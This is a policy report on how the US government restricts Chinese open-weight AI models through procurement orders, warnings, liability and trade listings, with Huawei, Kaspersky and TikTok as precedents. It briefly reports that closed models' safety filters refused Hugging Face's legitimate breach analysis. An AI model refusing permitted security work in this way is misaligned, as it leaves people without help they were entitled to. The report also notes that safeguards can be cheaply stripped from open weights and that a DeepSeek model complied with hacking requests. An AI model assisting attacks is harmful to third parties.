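# How governments restrict foreign open-weight AI models without banning them

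## What is an indirect restriction, and where can it take hold?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that others can download, run and change it. Many of the most capable ones come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. American companies use these models because they cost little and perform nearly as well as the leading closed models from the United States, but parts of the US government regard that use as a security problem. Officials have responded by stopping government offices from buying products built on the models, publishing warnings, proposing to hold companies responsible for security breaches, and threatening the developers with trade restrictions. These are indirect restrictions, which discourage or narrow the use of a model without a law forbidding the public to use it.

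### A downloaded copy and a hosted service

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's output in response to an input. Training sets their values at great expense, but afterward anyone who has the file can copy it like any other.

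The developer of a closed model keeps the model file. Customers use the model through an app or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another), and it runs on the developer's machines, as the American Action Forum explains in *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can download the file and use it however they like, Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*.

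DeepSeek offers an app and also releases its models' weights, which causes a good deal of confusion. When a civil servant types a question into the app, it goes to servers in China, but when an engineer downloads the weights and runs them on a machine in Ohio, the question stays on that machine. An intermediate option is to use a host, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it.

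| | Developer's own app or API | Another company's hosted service | Copy on the user's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompts? | The developer | The host | The user's organisation |
| Who can update the model? | The developer | The host | The user's organisation |
| Who can switch it off? | The developer | The host, though customers can move to another | The user's organisation |

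The effect of a restriction depends heavily on who holds the model file. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The letter could have this effect because Anthropic controlled all access to the models.

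In July, Hugging Face, an American company that runs a leading download site for open models, had to analyse a break-in to its systems. The safety filters on closed models blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware, and could guarantee that no sensitive data left the building. Z.ai could not have monitored or stopped the work, even if it had received a letter asking it to.

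### From developer to end user

Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights to Hugging Face on 27 July, the Jamestown Foundation reports in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Washington has little direct control over Moonshot, though it can try to deny the company American chips and software and can threaten sanctions. Beijing could forbid Moonshot to publish its next model, but none of these steps would recall weights that are already public.

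The download site is easier to regulate under American law. If a government could lawfully make Hugging Face remove the model file, new downloads from that address would stop, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

A restriction can also apply to hosts, which range from the largest cloud companies to small start-ups. They are attractive targets for regulation because each one may serve thousands of customers, has a legal address and keeps records. But customers who lose one host can look for another, perhaps abroad, or rent computers and run the weights themselves.

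A software vendor, such as Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding platform, may then build the model into a product. In April 2026 two House committee chairmen opened an inquiry into Anysphere and the rental platform Airbnb for building products on Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Both companies are deployers, meaning organisations that use a model in their work or build it into a product. The inquiry later expanded to include the delivery company DoorDash. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three firms used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. A government can press deployers through its contracts with them, through warnings, or through the threat of lawsuits.

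The user at the far end, such as someone asking a chatbot to rebook a trip, usually has no idea which model answers. A government can restrict users mainly as an employer. It can tell its own staff what they may run on official devices, but it has very little control over what anyone runs at home.

The chain also branches, because developers retrain, merge and compress open models, or train new ones on their outputs, and publish the results as derivative models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. In the joint report that closed their inquiry in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warn that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products that never disclose its origin. Every such step weakens model provenance,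 the record or proof of which earlier models a given model came from. A rule that names a developer can be applied reliably only if that record is reliable.

### Four instruments, and how they differ from a ban

Procurement rules govern what a government buys and what its employees and contractors may run on its systems. The main federal tool is the FASCSA order, named after the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An interagency council reviews a supplier and recommends action. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). An order requires agencies to stop buying a source's products, remove them from federal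 systems, or both. DHS has issued one against DeepSeek.

In an official warning, an agency publishes what it believes about a product. The warning is not binding, so companies decide for themselves how to respond. For example, in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities from American models.

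Liability rules leave the model available but change who pays when something goes wrong. If a host must compensate customers for a breach traced to a foreign model, it has to account for that financial risk and may stop offering the model.

The Commerce Department handles trade listings and supply-chain orders. Its Entity List names parties to whom nobody may export controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The list restricts exports to a developer, but not downloads of the developer's models. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is on the list, and American companies can still run its models, as Hugging Face did. Commerce can also restrict technology coming into the country under its ICTS rules, which let it prohibit or set conditions on transactions in information and communications technology from designated foreign adversaries.

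A statutory ban is a law passed by a legislature that forbids the general use or supply of a named product or class of products. Two kinds of measure nearly meet this definition.

Some statutes name a product but apply only to government. Early in 2025, Georgia and Kansas legislators introduced bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state-issued devices, as Inside Global Tech reports in *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A Senate bill, S. 765, would have agencies remove the DeepSeek application, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Although legislatures pass them, such laws are procurement rules and, like an executive order on official devices, place no restrictions on the public.

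The ICTS rules raise the opposite difficulty. A prohibition under them could bind every company in the country, and an affected business might reasonably call it a ban. It still counts as indirect because the term describes how a government makes a rule, regardless of how strict the rule is. An agency makes the decision under general powers, without a vote in Congress on the product. The agency has to justify the decision within the limits of those powers and can withdraw it without a new law.

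### Which risks survive on a local server

Governments give five main reasons for acting, and they respond very differently to the simple step of running the weights at home.

The first complaint against DeepSeek was about data. In 2025 the House Select Committee concluded that DeepSeek's website and app were a direct channel for gathering Americans' private data, CyberScoop reported. Virginia's governor cited possible access by the Chinese government and unencrypted transmission when he barred DeepSeek from state devices and networks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The DHS order also emphasises the transfer of prompts and personal details to China. These are serious objections to the hosted service, but they largely disappear when an organisation runs the weights on servers it controls, because the developer never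 receives the prompts.

Hidden behaviour, which includes deliberate backdoors, unintended vulnerabilities and political slant, stays in a model's weights wherever they run. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that by August 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, which found significant security vulnerabilities and close alignment with Communist Party positions. The official language on deliberate sabotage is more tentative. The DHS order says only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". A local operator can test the copy, isolate it from the internet and be sure that nobody else changes it, but testing may miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions.

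Purchasing restrictions also leave weak safeguards in place. CNAS reports that when CAISI asked a DeepSeek model to help with hacking and online fraud, it never refused, whereas similar American models refused almost every such request. But anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards from any open model, including American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner put the cost of doing so for one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The victims are mostly third parties. The same report describes an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Restricting what American agencies buy would not have hindered that attacker.

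Dependence is harder to classify. The House committees fear that Chinese developers, with state support, are selling below cost to win customers who will later find it expensive to leave. They point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. A local copy is a partial defence because it keeps working if the developer raises prices or stops offering the model. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many earlier releases, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, carry licences that permit broad use, modification and redistribution. But users can still lose access to new versions, and old models soon become uncompetitive.

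The last reason is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In April 2026 the White House alleged that China was running industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. How much the Chinese developers gained is disputed. Uren cites two doubters, the researcher Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, one of the companies with the most reason to complain. The grievance is about how the developer made the model, so running the model locally has no effect on it. Because distillation doesn't make the model less safe for the company that runs it, a restriction on these grounds is a penalty on the developer.

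So running the model locally removes most of the first risk, reduces the fourth and leaves the other three roughly unchanged. Governments that cite the flow of data to China have a strong case for restricting the app but a weak one for restricting the downloaded file.

### The proposals of 2025 and their return

The plan to discourage Chinese models by indirect means is older than Kimi K3. On 20 July 2026 Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, reported that the Trump administration had considered four measures the year before:

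- The Commerce Department looked at placing several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director weighed an advisory about the threat from Chinese AI developers.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have attached security guarantees and liability to the hosting of Chinese models.
- Commerce circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

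Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials then left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Kimi K3 also came out, with performance close to that of the best American systems. Support for restrictions then grew again, according to Axios. One of its sources described the approach as "slower and more durable" than a ban, and cited procurement rules, threats of Entity List designation and public pressure on companies that use the models.

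Axios relied on anonymous sources, and neither the White House nor Commerce responded to its questions, but its account fits what followed. Within days, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". According to *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, the DHS order against DeepSeek is dated 24 July, but the department did not publish it until 20 October. The warning about distillation came in September.

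The administration's approach was mixed. In August it completed a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which expressly states that nothing in it restricts open models already released. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, a lobbyist said that limits on Chinese models were a separate "access and procurement fight" still under negotiation.

Ball had predicted much of this. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes him as writing that officials need only "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He also warned that too much risk would deter the big cloud companies from serving the models and push start-ups towards less reputable hosts. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate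 their open-source competition. The two views are compatible, because a measure can address a real security concern and also protect an incumbent. This is one reason to examine what each instrument does.

### Reach, legality and resistance to evasion

Three tests make it possible to compare measures as different as a press release and a federal order. Reach is the part of the chain that a measure affects, whether by binding people or by frightening them. Legality is whether the measure would survive in court, which depends on whether the agency had the power to act, followed the procedure and gave reasons that support its decision. Resistance to evasion is how much effort someone needs to keep using the model despite the measure.

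The DHS order on DeepSeek, for example, covers federal civilian agencies, except for their national security systems, and leaves private computers and personal use alone. It names DeepSeek and its affiliates, though more than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful open models. Congress clearly gave DHS the power to issue such orders. But most of the risks that Bot Mutiny quotes from this one concern DeepSeek's own servers and apps, while the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A vendor that runs the weights on American servers could argue that those reasons do not apply to its product. Agencies may also evade the order unintentionally. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, says third-party products are the hard part, because an agency has to find out which of them contain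 DeepSeek's work before it can remove any.

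## What happened when these tools were used on Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok?

The United States had tried most of these measures before it applied them to AI models. It used warnings, purchasing rules and supply-chain orders against the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China begin their joint report on Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE, and argue that officials saw the danger early but acted years too late. The dates support this argument in Huawei's case. But the measures that worked depended on product features, such as a need for regular updates, and a downloaded model lacks several of these features.

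### Huawei and ZTE

In 2012 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence warned that Huawei and ZTE equipment posed a direct threat to American networks. The warning was not binding, and carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked.

Six years later, Congress passed its main purchasing restriction, Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018. It covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and certain products from three other Chinese companies, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. Both parts apply where the equipment is a substantial or essential component of a system, or critical technology within it.

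Part A, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from obtaining products or services that contain the listed equipment, and the same condition binds subcontractors. Part B, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with a company that uses the listed equipment anywhere in its business, even if only for work unrelated to the government. A company that sells desks to an agency and runs a Huawei network in its warehouse complies with Part A but not with Part B.

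DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), the rule that put Part B into effect, sets out its limits. Part B binds only the company that signs the contract, because an agency has no contract with the subcontractors. That company must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means searching the information it already has about who made its equipment, but it doesn't have to commission an audit. Agency heads could also grant one-time waivers that lasted until August 2022 at the latest.

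The three agencies estimated that Part B would cost industry at least $12 billion in its first year and the government another $11 billion, nearly all of it for paperwork. They assumed that about 103,000 contractors would each fill in a three-hour declaration 378 times a year, and that officials would spend as long reviewing them. They expected the burden to fall once companies could make a single annual declaration. They did not estimate the cost of removing the equipment because they had too little data on where it was.

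On 22 November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, barred carriers from spending subsidies from the Universal Service Fund on equipment from companies it designates as security threats. The fund supports service in rural and poor areas and was worth $8.3 billion a year, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Designates Huawei and ZTE as National Security Threats*. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) extends the bar to maintaining and upgrading existing equipment. The FCC (2020) made its designations of Huawei and ZTE final on 30 June 2020. Carriers could still buy the equipment with their own money, and no published figure shows how much new equipment the rule kept out.

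The FCC had also ordered carriers to report the Huawei and ZTE equipment they owned. According to TLP's *FCC Estimates $1.84 Billion Cost to Rip and Replace Huawei/ZTE Equipment* (2020), the 52 carriers that filed reports estimated that replacing it would cost $1.837 billion.

By then Congress had passed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act. The act created the Covered List, on which the FCC publishes equipment and services that Congress or a security agency has found to pose an unacceptable risk. The FCC (2026) dates the entries for Huawei and ZTE to 12 March 2021. The act also created a fund to reimburse smaller carriers for removing the listed equipment, which the industry calls "rip and replace".

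In November 2021 Congress told the FCC to stop authorising equipment on the list, and the FCC adopted the necessary rules a year later, according to its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). Nobody can lawfully import or sell a new device without an authorisation. Older models that were already authorised stayed on the market until 16 July 2026, when a ban on importing and marketing them took effect, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Owners may still use the equipment.

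Replacing the equipment cost far more than the carriers first reported. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, but the FCC later approved costs of $4.98 billion. The initial funding covered only about 39.5 percent of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion, which the FCC repaid in September 2026 with proceeds from a radio spectrum auction.

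With full funding, most carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish. Carriers had completed 13 of 126 projects by the FCC's December 2025 report and 53 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). That is 42 percent, nearly fourteen years after the original warning. The FCC gave most of the others more time. About 35 percent of the carriers that filed updates blamed late deliveries of replacement equipment, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Smaller shares cited worker shortages, bad weather, and slow permits for sites that include federal land. By late May the FCC had approved about $1.5 billion in claims, less than a third of the expected total.

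### Kaspersky

The action against Kaspersky began inside the government and moved faster. American intelligence agencies believed that the company's executives had close ties to the Russian government and that Russian law could force the company to help with espionage. Antivirus software is well suited to spying because it can read almost every file on a computer and regularly contacts its maker's servers.

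On 13 September 2017 DHS issued a binding operational directive, a type of order that civilian agencies must obey. CISA's *BOD 17-01* sets out three deadlines:

- Within 30 days, each agency had to search its systems for Kaspersky products and report what it found.
- Within 60 days, it had to give DHS a plan for removing them, including the costs and any replacements.
- At 90 days, it had to start carrying out the plan, and then report every 30 days until it had finished.

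The directive exempted national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. It also exempted Kaspersky's threat reports, training courses, and any Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. The last exemption mattered most because antivirus makers often license their scanning software to other firms. DHS's 2026 order against DeepSeek goes further by covering third-party products.

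DHS's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) gave Kaspersky and other affected businesses 45 days from publication to object, and the department promised a decision within 85. Two months after the directive, a DHS official told Congress that about 15 percent of agencies had found some trace of Kaspersky software. Most agencies therefore had nothing to remove, and the directive's direct effect on the company's sales was probably small.

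The effect on shops was more visible. Best Buy, the electronics chain, stopped selling Kaspersky software a few days before DHS acted, and Office Depot and Staples soon did the same, though no rule required them to. The FBI had been privately warning companies about Kaspersky for months, and news reports had made the suspicion public. Retailers had many other antivirus brands to sell, so they had little to gain by keeping this one.

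Congress then used the defence act for fiscal year 2018 to bar the whole federal government from using Kaspersky products. A contracting rule followed in June 2018. PubKGroup's *New Federal Contracting Rule Cuts Off Kaspersky* reports that the rule applied to contracts finalised after 16 July, including those for very small purchases and ordinary off-the-shelf goods, which many contracting rules exempt. The contract clause also covers Kaspersky components in other products, including embedded code, which DHS had not covered.

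Anyone outside government could still buy Kaspersky's software for another six years. In March 2022 the FCC put Kaspersky on the Covered List, which mainly affected carriers that receive subsidies. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used its ICTS powers to prohibit Kaspersky from supplying antivirus and cybersecurity software to anyone in the United States, including through companies that build it into their own products. New sales had to stop in July and updates at the end of September. Commerce did not penalise people who kept the software, but antivirus software soon loses its value without updates. Kaspersky closed its American business that summer.

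### TikTok and WeChat

The first measures against TikTok and Tencent's messaging app WeChat were the most sweeping, but they failed. In August 2020 President Trump signed orders against both apps and separately ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. The Commerce Department listed prohibited transactions, which would have made Apple and Google drop both apps from their stores. Federal judges blocked those restrictions before they took effect, and President Biden withdrew the orders behind them in June 2021.

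Governments then banned TikTok from their own devices. In December 2022 Congress ordered agencies to remove the app from federal phones and computers, and in February 2023 the White House budget office gave them 30 days to do it. A June 2023 rule extended the ban to devices that contractors use for federal work. More than half the states adopted their own bans. The bans do not appear to have reduced TikTok's popularity with the public. The company counted 150 million American users in March 2023, and 200 million, along with 7.5 million businesses, by January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026).

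In April 2024 Congress passed a law forbidding distribution of TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. App stores and hosting companies, not users, face penalties of up to $5,000 for each user they help to access or update the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

The TikTok case shows most clearly how much power the app stores have. TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January 2025, hours before the deadline, and returned the next day after Trump promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google, which faced billions of dollars in possible penalties, kept it out of their stores until 13 February, after the Justice Department had assured them in writing that they would not have to pay. In the meantime, people who already had the app could use it but not update it.

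Trump postponed enforcement several times while his officials negotiated. The last postponement ran to 23 January 2026, and the sale closed the day before, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 percent of the new American company, and ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) puts the price at about $14 billion, roughly what TikTok earns from American advertising in a year. The new company licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and has promised to retrain it on American data, with Oracle checking compliance.

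It isn't clear how much the law improved security. Fortune (2026) notes that the arrangement largely follows "Project Texas", under which ByteDance had offered in 2023 to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials inspect its code. The main difference is ownership, since six years of government pressure forced a sale.

Congress named TikTok but not WeChat in the 2024 law, and WeChat remained available to the public after the 2020 order failed.

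### What the measures depended on

The measures were most effective when the government could identify a person or company to bind legally, or a physical object to inspect. Kaspersky sold licences under its own name through shops and resellers. ByteDance had an American business worth billions of dollars that Congress could order it to sell. A developer that only publishes weights may have no American assets.

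Huawei's equipment is easy to find by comparison. A radio on a tower carries its maker's label, and the FCC can pay for its removal and send someone to check. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications Services for refusing access to two sites.

Kaspersky's customers needed updates, so the Commerce Department could make their existing copies of the software nearly useless without taking anything from them. Most people install TikTok through one of two app stores, so Congress could restrict the supply of an app with a vast audience by threatening a handful of companies.

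| Condition | Where it gave a measure force | Does it hold for a hosted service? | Does it hold for downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable seller | Kaspersky's software sales; TikTok's American business | Yes. The developer or host has accounts and customers | Partly. The developer is known at release, but others can pass on copies under new names |
| Physical equipment | Huawei and ZTE radios | Partly. The host's servers have an address, but the model on them is a file | No. Only the user's own computers are physical |
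| Dependence on updates | Kaspersky's virus definitions | Yes. The supplier can change or stop the service | No. The copy keeps working, though newer models overtake it |
| An app store or similar gateway | TikTok in Apple's and Google's stores | Yes for a phone app, less so for an API | Partly. A download site can remove the file, but existing copies remain |

The DeepSeek app is quite like TikTok, so a government could expect similar tools to work on it. A DeepSeek model on a company's own server isn't closely like any of the three cases. It is most like a Huawei radio that a carrier already owns, since both keep working without the maker's help. But people can copy the model, retrain it and give it a new name, which they can't do with a radio.

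Even with physical goods, the government struggled to restrict products built into other products. Huawei and ZTE went on the Covered List in March 2021, but the FCC kept authorising devices that contained their radio modules until October 2025. In July 2026 it extended the rule to other hardware parts that run code. It had also clarified the meaning of "produced by" so that companies could not avoid the list by rebranding, and it is now asking whether to require a list of every device's hardware and software components. Developers who work with open-weight models normally build on someone else's product, so a regulator would face this problem from the start.

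The reasonable inquiry in Section 889 would also be a weak tool here. Under it, a contractor must check its own records for a maker's name. If a software vendor has adapted a Qwen model and sells it under its own brand, those records may show only the vendor. The contractor could search honestly and still wrongly declare that it uses no Chinese model.

The cost comparison with Huawei is less alarming than the House committees suggest. They warn that replacing an embedded model can take months. Replacing the carriers' radios has taken years, partly because Congress left the programme short of money until the end of 2024, and partly because of late deliveries, too few workers, permits and weather. A lack of money could also delay a change of software, but most of the physical obstacles would disappear. Much of the expense would probably come from finding the models. Under Section 889, the agencies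 expected declarations to cost industry and government over $20 billion in a single year, while the FCC approved about $5 billion to replace the carriers' equipment. The two figures cover different groups of companies, and the first rests on rough assumptions, but they suggest that asking every supplier what it uses can cost more than removing the banned products that are found.

### Why broader prohibitions followed

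All three cases ended in a market-wide prohibition. Huawei and Kaspersky faced narrower measures first. With TikTok, the government tried a sweeping restriction in 2020, turned to device bans when the courts blocked it, and returned to a broad prohibition in 2024. Congress banned only TikTok directly by statute, and ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling the app. The Commerce Department acted against Kaspersky under its general powers, and the FCC closed the market to new Huawei equipment under rules that Congress had told it to write.

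The 2012 warning can fairly be called a failure, because carriers ignored it while the eventual cost of replacing their equipment grew. That judgment is less fair to the rules on government systems. DHS wanted Kaspersky off civilian agencies' computers, and the device bans were meant to keep TikTok off official phones. Neither could have protected the public, so the growth in TikTok's audience does not show that they failed. The broader prohibitions came after officials had decided that private use was a danger too.

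There is better evidence that the early steps supported later ones, at least in law. When the FCC cut off subsidies in 2019, it cited Section 889 as support. It later put Huawei and ZTE on the Covered List because Congress had made a finding against them in that section. In 2026 its staff relied on the list to stop imports of older models. They gave "particular weight" to the earlier findings in their notice (FCC *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026), and no commenter disputed the security concerns. Small businesses objected to the cost. One installer had $28,000 of Hikvision inventory and earned all its revenue from the brand. The staff replied that security outweighed such losses, and cited an industry group's point that buyers had found alternatives since the listing.

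So an early measure can produce an official finding that later agencies reuse and an inventory of who has the product, and it can give buyers several years to switch. An order against one AI developer could do the same, even if it removes very little at first. It could also make later restrictions too easy. The Covered List began with named companies, but since December 2025 the FCC has added whole classes of foreign-made goods: drones, then routers and, according to the FCC (2026), power inverters in July 2026. The FCC then had to waive its rules so that drones and routers already in use could keep receiving security updates.

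Three cases can't show that escalation is inevitable. People remember Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok partly because the government kept adding restrictions, and it sometimes stops, as it did with WeChat. Escalation also might not have the same effect on open-weight models. All three broad prohibitions applied to sellers, importers, app stores or hosts, and ordinary users could keep what they had. That was enough when the product needed updates, wore out, or ran on someone else's servers. To stop people from running weights they have already downloaded, a government would have to ban their use, and none of the three prohibitions banned use by the general public.

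## How far do US procurement rules reach?

The DHS order against DeepSeek binds far fewer people than the prohibitions on Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok did, since American businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). But the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so a vendor that sells the same product to all its customers might have to either replace its model or give up its federal customers.

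### From a referral to an order

Mayer Brown (2025) traces FASCSA, the 2018 act behind the order, to the 2017 Kaspersky directive, which DHS issued under powers meant for urgent cybersecurity problems. The act set up a standing procedure and a Federal Acquisition Security Council to run it. Eight agencies have seats on the council, according to McCarter & English (2024).

The procedure has five steps:

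1. Someone refers a supplier or a product to the council. Inside Government Contracts notes that the referral can come from outside the government.
2. The council reviews public and non-public information, and may recommend exclusion (an end to purchases), removal, or both.
3. The council notifies the supplier, which the act calls the "source". The notice gives the criteria the council used and as much of the evidence as it thinks safe to disclose. The source has 30 days to object.
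4. The head of Homeland Security, Defense or national intelligence decides whether to issue an order for the agencies and systems under their authority.
5. Agencies carry out the order or ask for an exception, and their contracting officers pass the restriction on to contractors.

If the three officials' orders together cover the whole government, the source is also removed from the shared contracts that many agencies buy through.

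Outsiders see very little of this until the end. The first order, against the Swiss backup-software company Acronis, took effect on 11 July 2025, but the Director of National Intelligence did not post it until 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The public entry, which Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces, gives no reasons and refers only to information that Acronis had received in its notice. DHS took longer to publish the DeepSeek order but included a summary of the risks.

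According to McCarter & English, the act also lets agency heads exclude a supplier more quickly "to address an urgent national security interest".

### What the DeepSeek order requires

Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 exempts civilian agencies' national security systems and their systems for sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely held intelligence material. Both are exempt because the act gives other officials authority over them.

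The exclusion half took effect as soon as DHS issued the order. Bot Mutiny reports that the exclusion extends to agencies' lists of approved products, service providers' equipment lists and online marketplaces. The removal half requires agencies to take DeepSeek's products off their systems immediately or seek an exception. For open-weight models, removal matters more than exclusion because it also covers copies that never went through purchasing. An engineer at an agency could have downloaded a DeepSeek model's free weights and installed it without the purchasing office knowing.

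Sources disagree on the date of the order. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the letter from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin to 26 June. Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) both give 24 July, which they say is the original release date printed on the order. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also puts it in July. The July date has better support, though Mullin may have signed the letter some weeks before DHS released it.

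The date matters because agencies had to request exceptions "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. If they began with publication on 20 October, they end on 19 December. According to Bot Mutiny, the notice does not specify which date applies. Johnson describes the rule as a duty to apply 60 days in advance, but the wording that Bot Mutiny quotes sets a deadline. If the period began in July, agencies could still have applied in time, because the order was addressed to them. But a software vendor whose product contained a DeepSeek model would have had no public notice of the order before the deadline, and so little chance to ask its customers to apply.

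An agency that wants an exception must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and describe any other protections it could use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or refuses the request in writing.

The order emphasizes DeepSeek's hosted service, and its footnotes accordingly cite the company's privacy policy, a House committee report and a study of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure. One of DHS's objections is that the service may track users' devices. Johnson observes that some of the order's privacy concerns could apply equally to other Chinese and American models.

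The interim advice has the same emphasis. DHS encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, log more activity and watch for data leaving until they finish removing DeepSeek. Those precautions make sense for an app that sends prompts to China. They would reveal nothing on a server with no outside connection, even if the model had a hidden flaw.

### How the order becomes binding on contractors

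An order under the act instructs agencies. It binds a private company only through a clause in its contract, so a vendor needs to know which clause it has signed and whether the order applies through that clause.

An interim rule published in October 2023 introduced the first such clauses (Federal Register, 2023). It also required contracting officers to add them to existing indefinite-delivery contracts, under which an agency makes purchases over several years. The main clause, 52.204-30, bars contractors from supplying a prohibited product or using one in performing the contract. SamSearch explains that DHS orders apply to civilian purchases and Defense Department orders to military ones.

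The clause requires contractors to search for orders in the System for Award Management, the database in which companies register to sell to the government. They must check it again at least every three months during the contract, and report within three business days of finding that they have supplied or used something prohibited. The same duties apply to subcontractors, including those that sell ordinary commercial software. Like Section 889, *52.204-30* requires only a "reasonable inquiry", not an audit.

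The government is replacing this clause as it rewrites its purchasing regulations. The model text in the Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026) groups FASCSA orders with the restrictions on Chinese telecommunications equipment and on business with Sudan and Iran. DHS has adopted two consolidated texts, provision 52.240-90 for bidders' declarations and clause 52.240-91 for the prohibitions.

Agencies have been adopting the new text through "class deviations", which let them depart from the existing regulations before the formal rules are ready. They were still doing so in April, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Quarter 2026 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review* (2026). Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the government has since started formal rulemaking, with four proposed rules on other parts of the regulations. So a new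 DHS contract should contain clause 52.240-91, while an older contract may still contain 52.204-30.

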